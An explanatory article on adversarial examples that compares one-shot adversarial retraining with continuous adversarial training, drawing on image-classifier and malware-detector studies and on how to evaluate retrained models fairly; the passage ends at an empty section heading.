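# One-shot adversarial retraining and continuous adversarial training

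## Adversarial examples and the two ways of training on them

One-shot adversarial retraining and continuous adversarial training are two methods for making a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. In both methods, the defender generates such examples, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. In one-shot retraining, the defender runs the attack once, adds the results to the training set and trains the model again. In continuous adversarial training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current version of the model as it learns.

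### An image and a malicious program

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed a faint pattern from GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into the ImageNet categories, and added it to the photograph. The pattern changed pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, so a person still sees the same panda. GoogLeNet had labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

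Attacks with malware are harder because the altered file still has to run and do its damage. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate malicious from harmless Windows programs. They then attacked it with AIMED, a tool that alters a program file, runs the result on an isolated machine to check that it still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to produce more variants. The forest classified 90.60% of unaltered test files correctly. Of the 1,069 malicious test files it caught unaltered, it still caught 76.25% after AIMED altered them, so roughly 250 got through. Dyrmishi and colleagues call such an attack realistic because its outputs are valid real objects, in this case programs that still run.

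### What the attacker may do and know

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) fixes part of the threat model by assuming throughout that the attacker acts only after training has ended and can tamper with inputs, but not with the model or its training data. This excludes poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training set.

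The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the allowed changes as a set S. For images, they mostly let S contain every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. This is called an ℓ∞ bound, while an ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget has to be small enough that the true label still applies to the changed input. Mądry and colleagues object to an earlier evaluation at ε = 0.7 for this reason. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which nobody could label. A network that resists attacks within one budget may also have little resistance outside it. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with ε = 0.3 on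 MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell sharply against attacks with ε slightly above 0.3.

A bound on numerical change makes less sense for programs, so the threat model instead lists the allowed edits and requires the program to keep its function.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of an online service would. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an adversarial example made against one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. This is called transfer, and the model the example was made against is the source model. An attacker without access to the real model can therefore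 train a substitute, called a surrogate, make adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real target. The surrogate is usually differentiable. Yuan and colleagues describe experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which examples also transferred between different types of model, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Two attacks on differentiable models

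Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ so as to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y of the input x. An attacker who knows the weights can hold θ still and adjust x so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

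The gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and at what rate. The method ignores the rate and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a property of linear models to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose a model computes the weighted sum w·x over n inputs, with weights of average size m. Adding ε·sign(w) to the input raises the sum by εmn. Each input changes by at most ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, and an image has many. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the one-step attack finds the worst possible change within the budget. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks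 behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

A deep network is still only roughly linear, and only near x, so a long single step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. With a per-pixel bound, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a random point inside the budget. When they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will do little better than PGD. The experiments support this for their networks but do not rule out rare points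 with much higher loss that gradient steps fail to reach.

Neither formula applies directly to programs or to forests. A standard forest has no useful gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a neural-network surrogate trained on the same files. They checked the altered feature values against constraints that any valid file must satisfy, and none of the PGD examples passed.

### Clean and robust accuracy

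Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked test inputs, and it is meaningful only alongside the attack, the budget and the model attacked. The figures below illustrate this for a single network, which Mądry and colleagues trained with continuous adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used ε = 8 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

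| Attack at ε = 8 | Source model of the examples | Accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

The seven-step attack lowered the network's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points when run on the network itself, but by only 1.3 points when run on a source model without adversarial training (the last row). Reporting only that row could make the network look almost immune to adversarial examples.

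Mądry and colleagues count correct answers over the whole evaluation set, including images that the network misclassified before any attack. The 76.25% for the malware forest covers only files that the forest detected before the attack, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

### The two procedures

One-shot retraining starts from a model with weights θ₀, trained in the ordinary way on a training set D. The defender attacks the inputs in D, pairs each altered input x′ with its original correct label y, and obtains a second set, D^a. Then the defender trains again on D ∪ D^a, the union of the two. For a model that learns by minimising a loss, the second training solves

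$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(\theta, x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x',y)\in D^a} L(\theta, x', y)$$

The old weights θ₀ enter this expression only through D^a, the adversarial set that the defender computed before the second training began. D^a stays fixed while θ changes.

Continuous adversarial training has the attack inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

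Mądry and colleagues state the formula as an average over all possible data, while the version here averages over the training set. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss on each input. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce this worst-case loss. Because the loss depends on θ, the worst δ can change with each weight update. The defender therefore attacks a batch of training inputs, updates the weights on the perturbed batch, and attacks the next batch using the new weights, which requires running an attack throughout training.

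In continuous adversarial training, a low enough min-max loss means that no allowed perturbation of the training inputs fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses to find one. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, so this assurance is partial. In one-shot retraining, a low loss on D ∪ D^a means that the model handles the examples in D^a, but a new attack on the retrained model may find others that fool it.

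One-shot retraining, by contrast, works with any learning algorithm that accepts a labelled data set, so Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it as suited to both traditional algorithms and neural networks.

Several schedules lie between these two. In repeated retraining, the defender attacks the latest model, retrains it, and repeats this for several rounds. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe adversarial fine-tuning, in which a network trains on clean inputs for some epochs (passes through the data), then only on adversarial inputs for some more.

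### Early history

Attackers were altering inputs to get past classifiers well before deep learning, as when spammers added characters to their messages. Yuan and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues with the first formal treatment of the problem, as a game between an adversary and a simple probabilistic classifier. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image classifiers had the same weakness and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

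They also trained on the examples, and their schedule was closer to the continuous method than later descriptions suggest. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training set, and continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. They kept separate pools for different layers of the network, since they perturbed the outputs of hidden layers as well as the images. Each new example required an optimisation that took a lot of computation, which made it difficult to experiment much with the idea, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

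FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues could afford new examples throughout training, and they minimised an equal mixture of two losses:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) describes training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, with the adversarial ones "continually" updated to resist the current version of the model. On MNIST, at ε = 0.25, the error rate under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fell from 89.4% for an ordinarily trained network to 17.9% for one trained on the mixture. Examples made against the original network produced 19.6% errors on the new one, slightly more than the attack on the new network itself. This was a first hint that a one-step attack may understate how vulnerable a model trained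 against it remains. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD) and formulated the procedure as a min-max problem.

In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues explicitly distinguished adversarial retraining, which they define as training on D ∪ D^a, from adversarial training, which adds new examples to the original data "continuously".

### How to tell which procedure a paper used

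Few authors follow this terminology. The documentation for OpenAttack, a software toolkit for attacking text classifiers, uses "adversarial training" for the one-shot procedure on its page *Adversarial Trainning* [sic]. Yuan and colleagues use the heading "Adversarial (Re)training" for methods that generate examples in every step of training. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the defence of Szegedy and colleagues as retraining, although its pool of adversarial examples kept changing.

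Broad definitions of adversarial training don't distinguish between the two methods. Wiyatno and colleagues define it as including adversarial examples in the training set, and cite Goodfellow and colleagues for it, whose examples changed throughout training. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any integration of adversarial examples into training. The phrase also has an unrelated meaning in work on generative adversarial networks, where two networks train against each other.

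The surest way to tell the two methods apart is to check where the attack runs in the code or pseudocode. OpenAttack's script attacks a finished model, merges the successful examples with the training data, and then starts a second training run. It attacks once more afterward to measure the result, but doesn't train on those examples. Continuous adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop, using the model's current weights.

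If the code isn't published, the description of the experiment usually shows which method was used. A fixed number of adversarial examples suggests one-shot retraining. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for instance, retrained their random forest for malware detection on altered versions of 1,500 files. A min-max formula, or attack settings such as "7 steps of size 2" among the training details, suggests continuous adversarial training. Each experiment is worth checking separately, since the same authors may use several procedures. Dyrmishi and colleagues used one-shot retraining for the forest, continuous adversarial training for a network that detects botnet traffic, and fine-tuning for their text classifiers, with one new adversarial example per sentence in each adversarial epoch. They call all three "adversarial hardening".

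## How to carry out one-shot retraining

The hardest parts of one-shot retraining are choosing the attack and deciding what to do with its output. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried the procedure with four different attacks on their random forest for Windows malware, and only one made the forest noticeably harder to fool.

### Threat model, source model and starting points

The defender starts by defining the threat model, which determines which inputs the defender should attack. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing from making a harmless file look malicious, so Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only malicious files. If an attacker could benefit from any kind of mistake, the defender would attack inputs from every class.

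They also assumed that the defender either has no access to the attacker's method, which is AIMED in this study, or lacks the computing time to run it often enough. Such a defender has to retrain on examples from attacks that need less computing time. Retraining on AIMED's output thus serves as a benchmark for those attacks, since the assumed defender could not do it.

The source model should be the one the defender intends to deploy, trained in the ordinary way, because a different model may have different weaknesses. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a forest of 100 trees on 24,222 features of each file, such as its headers and the functions it imports. They used 70% of their 17,584 files for training, 15% for testing and 15% for evaluating the retraining. Half of the files were malicious, and the harmless half contained equal numbers of packed and unpacked files. A packed program is compressed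 or encrypted and unpacks itself when it starts. Malware authors often pack their programs, so a classifier that rarely sees harmless packed files can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware.

Starting points for the attack should come from the training split only. An altered file still shares most of its features with the original, so a defender who attacks a test file and trains on the result is in effect training on test data. The same leak occurs if the defender merges the original and adversarial files before splitting them at random. It is safer to split first and keep every altered file in the same split as its original. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't say which split their starting files came from, but the two smaller splits held only about 1,300 malicious files each, far too few for the 6,000 they attacked in their largest experiment.

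Some leaks are harder to notice, such as one in the OpenAttack documentation's example script, which retrains a small sentiment classifier. The script attacks only training sentences, but it builds the vocabulary from the training, validation and test sentences together. Every test word therefore has its own entry in the model, whereas a deployed classifier would have to treat some of those words as unknown. The leak is easy to fix, though its effect here is probably small because training never updates the entries for words that occur only in the test split.

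The script attacks every training sentence that the model classifies correctly and skips the rest, which the model already misclassifies. If the attack is slow, the defender can attack a random sample instead, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did with 1,500 malicious files. A forest often fits its training data almost perfectly, so attacks on training files may fail more often than attacks on new files. If few attacks succeed, the defender can divide the training split into parts and attack each part using a model trained on the others.

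### Choosing the attack

For a neural network that classifies images, the defender can run PGD on the network itself. PGD is fast, standard libraries include it, and every result is a valid image. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the defender has three other options.

One option is to attack a surrogate model, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did by running 100 steps of PGD on a neural network instead of the random forest. Both models ranked malicious files above harmless ones about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, but an example that fools the network may not fool the forest. A defender should therefore run every example through the real model before using it. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many of their PGD examples also fooled the forest.

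Another option is a search that needs only the model's outputs. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that alters feature values, keeps the more promising variants and alters them again. It accepts constraints, which someone who knows the file format has to write. For Windows files, one constraint is that the number of imported functions marked as present must not exceed the file's total import count. Dyrmishi and colleagues derived some of the constraints from files that AIMED had produced, so a defender without AIMED would have had less to work from. They also ran MoEvA2 without constraints, a version they call U-MoEvA2.

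The defender can also alter the real objects, as AIMED does. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) does this with a tool called AutoRobust, whose only assumption about the attacker's edits is that they preserve the program's function. The main advantage is that every example is something an attacker could send. The drawback is that the defender has to put together a set of safe edits and an isolated machine for running live malware.

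Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the average time each attack in their study took to generate one example. The last column shows that time multiplied by 1,500.

| Domain | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Time for 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (changes characters) | No | 0.15 | 4 minutes |
| Text | PWWS (substitutes synonyms) | Yes | 0.57 | 14 minutes |
| Text | TextFooler (substitutes synonyms) | Yes | 0.7 | 18 minutes |
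| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 3 minutes |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (obeys traffic constraints) | Yes | 0.95 | 24 minutes |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 3 seconds |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 15 hours |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 19 hours |

For text and botnet traffic, the realistic attacks finish 1,500 examples within half an hour, so a defender who retrains only once has little reason to avoid them. In the malware study, only PGD takes little computing time. MoEvA2 takes about four fifths as long as AIMED, so it mainly saves the engineering work of editing and running real files. The 19-hour figure for AIMED may be too low, because the study elsewhere gives a processing time of one to two minutes per file, or 25 to 50 hours for 1,500 files.

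A defender can speed up realistic attacks by working out in advance how each possible edit changes an app's features. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* for two attacks on Android apps, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which need more than 200 seconds per example when they edit real apps. The attacks could then search among those feature changes without building an app each time, which cut the time to about one second per example. At those rates, 1,500 examples would take 25 minutes instead of more than 83 hours. One second was still too slow for their continuous training, where a single pass through the data could take 15 hours, but it would suit a defender who runs the attacks only once.

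### Keeping the right label and discarding invalid objects

An adversarial example should be given its original's label only if the attack has left the true label unchanged. AIMED tests for that by running each altered program, but text has no equivalent test, and substituting a few synonyms can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. In a doctoral thesis, Dyrmishi surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 original and altered texts from nine attacks. The participants put 28.14% of the adversarial texts in a different class from the original. People also disagree about some unaltered texts, so the attacks may not account for the whole figure. Still, a defender who retrains on such texts without reading a sample may add many wrong labels.

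The defender should also discard objects that could not exist or would not work. In the malware study, the quick check against known constraints rejected all of the PGD examples and 98% of those from U-MoEvA2. All of the MoEvA2 examples passed, but passing doesn't prove that a working program with those features exists. Running the file gives stronger evidence, but even that can be insufficient. Bostani and colleagues point out that some attacks append bytes to parts of a file that never execute, and that a detector's preprocessing may remove those bytes before classification. Training on such a file would then prepare the model for a change that never reaches it.

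Invalid examples can also damage clean performance. Bostani and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a single flat boundary, on a compact set of 379 app features. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 71.3% after ordinary training, 51.8% after training with PGD and 70.9% after training with PK-Greedy, whose examples correspond to real apps. They suggest that invalid examples push the boundary into regions that no real app occupies. Their deep network lost little, falling from 82.8% to 81.5% with PGD at a larger budget. These models had continuous training, so adding a few examples once may do less harm.

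Failed attacks can be kept in the retraining data or left out. OpenAttack's script keeps only the successes, which concentrates the new data on the model's mistakes. Keeping the failures adds some variety, but mostly repeats what the model has already learned. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't state whether all 1,500 of their AIMED files had evaded the forest. Only about one in four did so in their test, so the retraining set may have included files that the forest already detected.

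### How many examples to add, and how heavily to count them

Adding only malware changes the balance between the classes. If the training split in the malware study was half malicious, like the whole collection, it held about 6,150 files of each class. Adding 1,500 adversarial files raises the malicious share from 50% to 55%, and adding 6,000 raises it to 66%. A model trained on the enlarged set may flag more files, both benign and malicious, because malware has become more common. It would then catch more altered malware without having learned anything about the alterations, and would raise more false alarms.

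Weights can prevent this. Let n be the number of original malicious files, m the number of adversarial ones, and λ the weight of each adversarial file in the loss. If every original malicious file has the weight

$$w = 1 - \frac{\lambda m}{n}$$

and every harmless file keeps the weight 1, the malicious class counts for as much as before, because wn + λm = n. With m = 1,500, n = 6,150 and λ = 1, w is about 0.76. Most software for training forests and neural networks accepts such weights. The defender can raise λ to make the model pay more attention to the adversarial files, at the expense of the original malware.

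Even with weights, the model can learn to treat the traces of an attack tool as a sign of malice if every file that carries them is malicious. The same problem arises with packing. Dyrmishi and colleagues took care to include packed files in the harmless class, but the adversarial files they added were all malicious. One remedy is to apply the same edits to some harmless files and add those to the training set, labelled as harmless. The defender would also need to test on edited harmless files, since they can't tell from clean accuracy alone whether the model now flags every file with such edits.

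No formula gives the right number of examples. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share and raising it while watching both clean performance and robustness. In their experiments with continuous training, larger shares often made deep networks more robust with little loss of clean performance. The linear model also became more robust, but its clean performance dropped sharply. Bostani and colleagues advise against using the full share with linear models. A one-shot defender can follow the same approach with little computation, because the attack has to run only once and trying each additional share requires only another training run.

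### Refitting the model and resetting the threshold

The second training run can start from scratch or continue from the existing model. Starting from scratch makes the old and new models easier to compare, because they then differ only in their data and in random choices such as the initial weights. It also suits a forest of decision trees better, because if a defender kept the old trees and added new ones, the old trees would still vote as they did before.

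Continuing from the trained weights saves time with a large network. OpenAttack's script does this, training the same weights for ten more epochs after the first ten. Any improvement could then come partly from the extra epochs, so the defender should also train a control for ten more epochs on the original data alone. The script checks validation accuracy after each epoch to keep the best weights, but it never stores the best accuracy so far, so it always ends with the weights from the last epoch. This flaw is easy to copy. The script also runs its final attack on the training sentences, although the test sentences would give a fairer measure.

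Chance also affects the results. Bostani and colleagues found that the F1 score of the same model could vary between runs with identical settings, and they recommend fixing the random seeds in large studies. A defender retraining only one model can repeat the run with several seeds to see how much of a small gain is due to luck.

The last step is to choose the decision threshold again. Suppose the model gives each file a probability p of being malicious, and the defender has added malware without adjusting the weights, so that malware counts r times as much as before. If the new malware resembled the old, the odds p/(1 − p) would rise by a factor of about r for every file. To flag the same files as before, a threshold of one half would have to move to

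$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

In the malware study, r is about 1.24 for 1,500 added files, which gives a threshold of 0.55. For 6,000 files, the threshold would be 0.66. Adversarial files aren't exactly like the old ones, so the formula only indicates the likely size of the shift.

To set the threshold, the defender runs the retrained model on clean, harmless validation files that were not used in training and picks the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. The original and retrained models should have the same false-alarm rate when the defender compares them. The validation set must be large enough to measure the chosen rate. One of the smaller splits in the malware study has about 1,300 harmless files, so a rate of 1% means about 13 false alarms. A rate of 0.1% means only one or two, which is too few to set a threshold reliably. Adding adversarial malware to the validation set would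 tempt the defender to lower the threshold until the model caught that particular attack, which would cause more false alarms. Dyrmishi and colleagues report clean accuracy but no false-alarm rates.

### What retraining did for the malware forest

Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same 1,500 malicious files as starting points for all four attacks and retrained the forest separately on each attack's output.

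| Adversarial examples added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| 1,500 from PGD on the surrogate | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| 1,500 from MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| 1,500 from U-MoEvA2 | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| 1,500 from AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Retraining on AIMED's output raised robust accuracy by 19 percentage points, or about 200 of the 1,069 files attacked. Retraining on output from the other three attacks changed it by less than one point in either direction, or about ten files at most, which chance alone could easily produce in a sample of that size. The rise in clean accuracy is also small. The paper's text gives it as 1.60%, but the accuracies in the table differ by 0.60 points, or about 16 files if they were measured on the 15% test split. Retraining therefore did no visible harm to clean accuracy, but the rise is too small to show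 that it helped.

The failed attacks serve as a control. They added as much malware as AIMED did and so shifted the class balance by the same amount, but robust accuracy did not change. The improvement with AIMED must therefore come from what its examples contain.

More examples from the failed attacks didn't help either. Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number from 1,500 to 6,000, using new starting files, and robust accuracy against AIMED stayed flat for all three attacks. Generating 6,000 examples took PGD about 12 seconds, but at 36 seconds per example it would have taken MoEvA2 60 hours, roughly three times as long as generating the 1,500 AIMED examples that worked.

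### Why the other attacks did not help

The paper explains the difference by comparing how the attacks changed the same files, starting with the direction of the changes. Each attack moves a file from one point in feature space to another, and the cosine similarity of two such moves is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity to AIMED's moves was 0.39 for PGD and for both versions of MoEvA2, which corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees.

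They also measured the size of each move, which they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x_{nn})}$$

Here D is Euclidean distance, x is the original file, x′ is the altered one, and x_nn is the nearest file that the model correctly classifies as harmless. A value of 1 means the attack moved the file as far as its nearest harmless neighbour. The average was 0.02 for PGD and MoEvA2 and 0.01 for U-MoEvA2, compared with 42.26 for AIMED.

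A typical AIMED edit may be far less extreme than the average ratio of 42 suggests. Dyrmishi's thesis gives that average a standard deviation of 629.34, a number that the original paper printed beside MoEvA2. Such a large spread suggests that a few extreme files dominate the average, since the ratio becomes very large whenever a malicious file has an almost identical harmless neighbour. However, there is other evidence that AIMED makes larger changes than PGD. PGD's largest change stopped growing once its budget reached 0.1, and it was still much smaller than AIMED's.

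Tiny changes are a particular problem for a forest. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and a change that crosses none of them leaves the file in the same place in the tree. Many of the PGD examples may therefore have been effectively duplicates of malware already in the forest's training data. That would fit the result, although the paper doesn't test it.

The attacks also changed different features. PGD altered nearly all of them. Both versions of MoEvA2 altered only features that describe how often each byte value occurs, probably because the constraints on those are easier to satisfy. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features that record imported functions. It altered 350 features in more than half of its files, and 266 of those in every file. Retraining on the other attacks gave the forest few examples of that pattern.

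The direction and size of an attack's changes to inputs don't fully explain how much protection retraining on it gives. In the text study, the unrealistic attack closely matched the realistic one on both measures but gave only part of the protection. A defender can still use the measures as a quick screen by generating a few dozen realistic examples and checking whether a faster attack moves the same inputs in a similar way. *From Testing to Defenses*, a later blog post about the study, proposes using a small set of realistic examples to steer faster attacks towards the model's real weaknesses.

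Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, no larger number will. Their results for the malware forest support this, since they stayed flat with up to 6,000 examples. But the conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, because Bostani and colleagues found cases where a larger share of unrealistic examples did improve robustness, although they used different models and continuous training.

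### How far the result reaches

The forest that reached 95.24% was trained on AIMED's output and tested on different files that AIMED had also modified. AIMED changed the same 266 features every time, so the forest may have learned to recognise AIMED's edits without becoming better at detecting malware altered in other ways.

Bostani and colleagues show how large that gap can be. They trained a deep network on examples from PK-Greedy and reported 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, although both attacks produce realistic Android malware. Continuous training didn't prevent the problem, and there is no reason to expect one round of retraining to do better. For the Windows forest, GAMMA is one candidate for a second test. It produced more realistic adversarial files than the other methods in *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning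 Models*, and they fooled both a neural network and a detector built from boosted decision trees.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also don't state, in the paper or its appendix, whether they ran AIMED again on each retrained forest or reused the files they had made against the original one, so the 95.24% may not come from a fresh attack. They write that they evaluated malicious test files which the model detected, "1069 for the clean model", which suggests that they selected files separately for each forest. That would fit a fresh attack but doesn't establish one, and the thesis is no clearer. If they reused the old files, the 95.24% shows only that the retrained forest handles examples made against the original.

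## How to test a retrained model

The 95.24% for the malware forest is hard to interpret because it isn't clear which forest AIMED attacked. A tester can avoid this problem by attacking both the old and the new model and reporting the results separately. That takes three measurements, all on test inputs that played no part in training or tuning:

- **Clean accuracy.** Both models classify the unaltered inputs.
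- **Accuracy on stored examples.** The tester attacks the inputs using the old model, keeps the altered versions and gives them to the new model.
- **Accuracy under a fresh attack.** The tester attacks the same inputs again, this time using the new model.

### What the results mean

Comparing accuracy on clean inputs before and after retraining shows whether the model got worse on ordinary inputs, and the drop can be large. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained a CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on images with large FGSM perturbations, and its error on clean test images rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. When they used the much smaller DeepFool perturbations instead, the error fell slightly, from 11.5% to 11.2%.

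Accuracy on stored adversarial examples measures how well the retrained model resists an attacker who reuses examples prepared before the update, while accuracy under a fresh attack measures how well it resists one who can study the new model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so accuracy under a fresh attack matters more.

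| Accuracy on stored examples | Accuracy under a fresh attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model handles the old examples, but new ones are easy to find. |
| High | High | The model resists this attack, or the attack is too weak. |
| Low | Low | Retraining failed even on examples like those in the training set. |
| Low | High | The fresh attack isn't working properly. |

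The last row holds because every stored example is within the budget that the threat model allows, so a thorough attack on the new model would find it or something at least as harmful. If the stored examples cause more errors than the fresh attack, the fresh attack has missed some harmful changes. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues was a mild case, with slightly more errors on old examples than on new ones. The safest way to combine the results is to count an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly in every test.

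### Four attacks on one retrained network

In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li made all three measurements on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.37%. For each of four attacks, they added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 original training images, retrained the network and attacked it again. The fooling rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

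| Attack | Fooling rate before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on stored examples | Fooling rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 82% | 92.25% | 91.09% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.82% | 92.45% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 92.02% | 90.13% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 92.37% | 90.80% | 99% |

After retraining, accuracies on stored examples from the four attacks were within one percentage point of each other, but rerunning the attacks gave fooling rates from 13% to 99%. Testing only on the stored examples would have made retraining look equally successful against all four attacks.

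The universal perturbation is a single pattern that a separate generator network produces and the attacker adds to every image. The retrained network therefore had only one pattern to learn, and retraining on only 9,000 examples lowered the fooling rate to 26%. The paper doesn't state whether the generator was trained again on the retrained network. It attributes the higher FGSM rate to FGSM's access to the new gradients, which suggests that the generator had no such access. If so, the 13% rate comes from an attack that wasn't fully adapted to the retrained network, and a new generator might find another pattern that works.

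Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining easily defends networks because few attackers have continuing access to a network's gradients. But they didn't test an attack that doesn't need this access, in which the attacker trains a surrogate of the retrained network, makes adversarial examples on the surrogate, and uses them against the retrained network.

### Why a 99% fooling rate can mislead

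The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results can't show whether retraining improved the network, even though they look like a complete failure. Both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, with no fixed limit on the size of that change.

DeepFool is the easier one to follow. For a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

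$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than three repetitions. Since nothing limits the total length of the change, the attack succeeds on almost any network. If retraining had made every image ten times harder to alter, the fooling rate could still have been 99%.

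The remedy is to record the size of each successful change. Let d(x) be the smallest change that the attack found for input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model misclassifies x unaltered. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of test inputs that need a larger change:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Here D is the test set, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Running DeepFool once on each model gives the whole curve. Thakur and colleagues could have computed it from the images they had already generated, but they don't report the sizes of the changes before or after retraining. The alternative is to fix a budget and count only the changes that stay within it.

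Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated DeepFool examples once, trained their networks for five more epochs on those images alone, and ran DeepFool again. The average change needed to fool the network, relative to the length of the image vector, rose by 50% for their MNIST networks and by about 40% for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. A fooling rate would not have shown this gain. The gain was still small in absolute terms, since a 40% increase takes the CIFAR-10 network from 0.023 to only about 0.032. It matters mainly for attacks whose perturbation limit falls between the old and new distances.

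The network in the 2020 study may have improved by a similar amount. The study shows that tests on stored examples are a poor guide to what a fresh attack can do, but it doesn't show that retraining achieved nothing.

### Known and new examples in medical images

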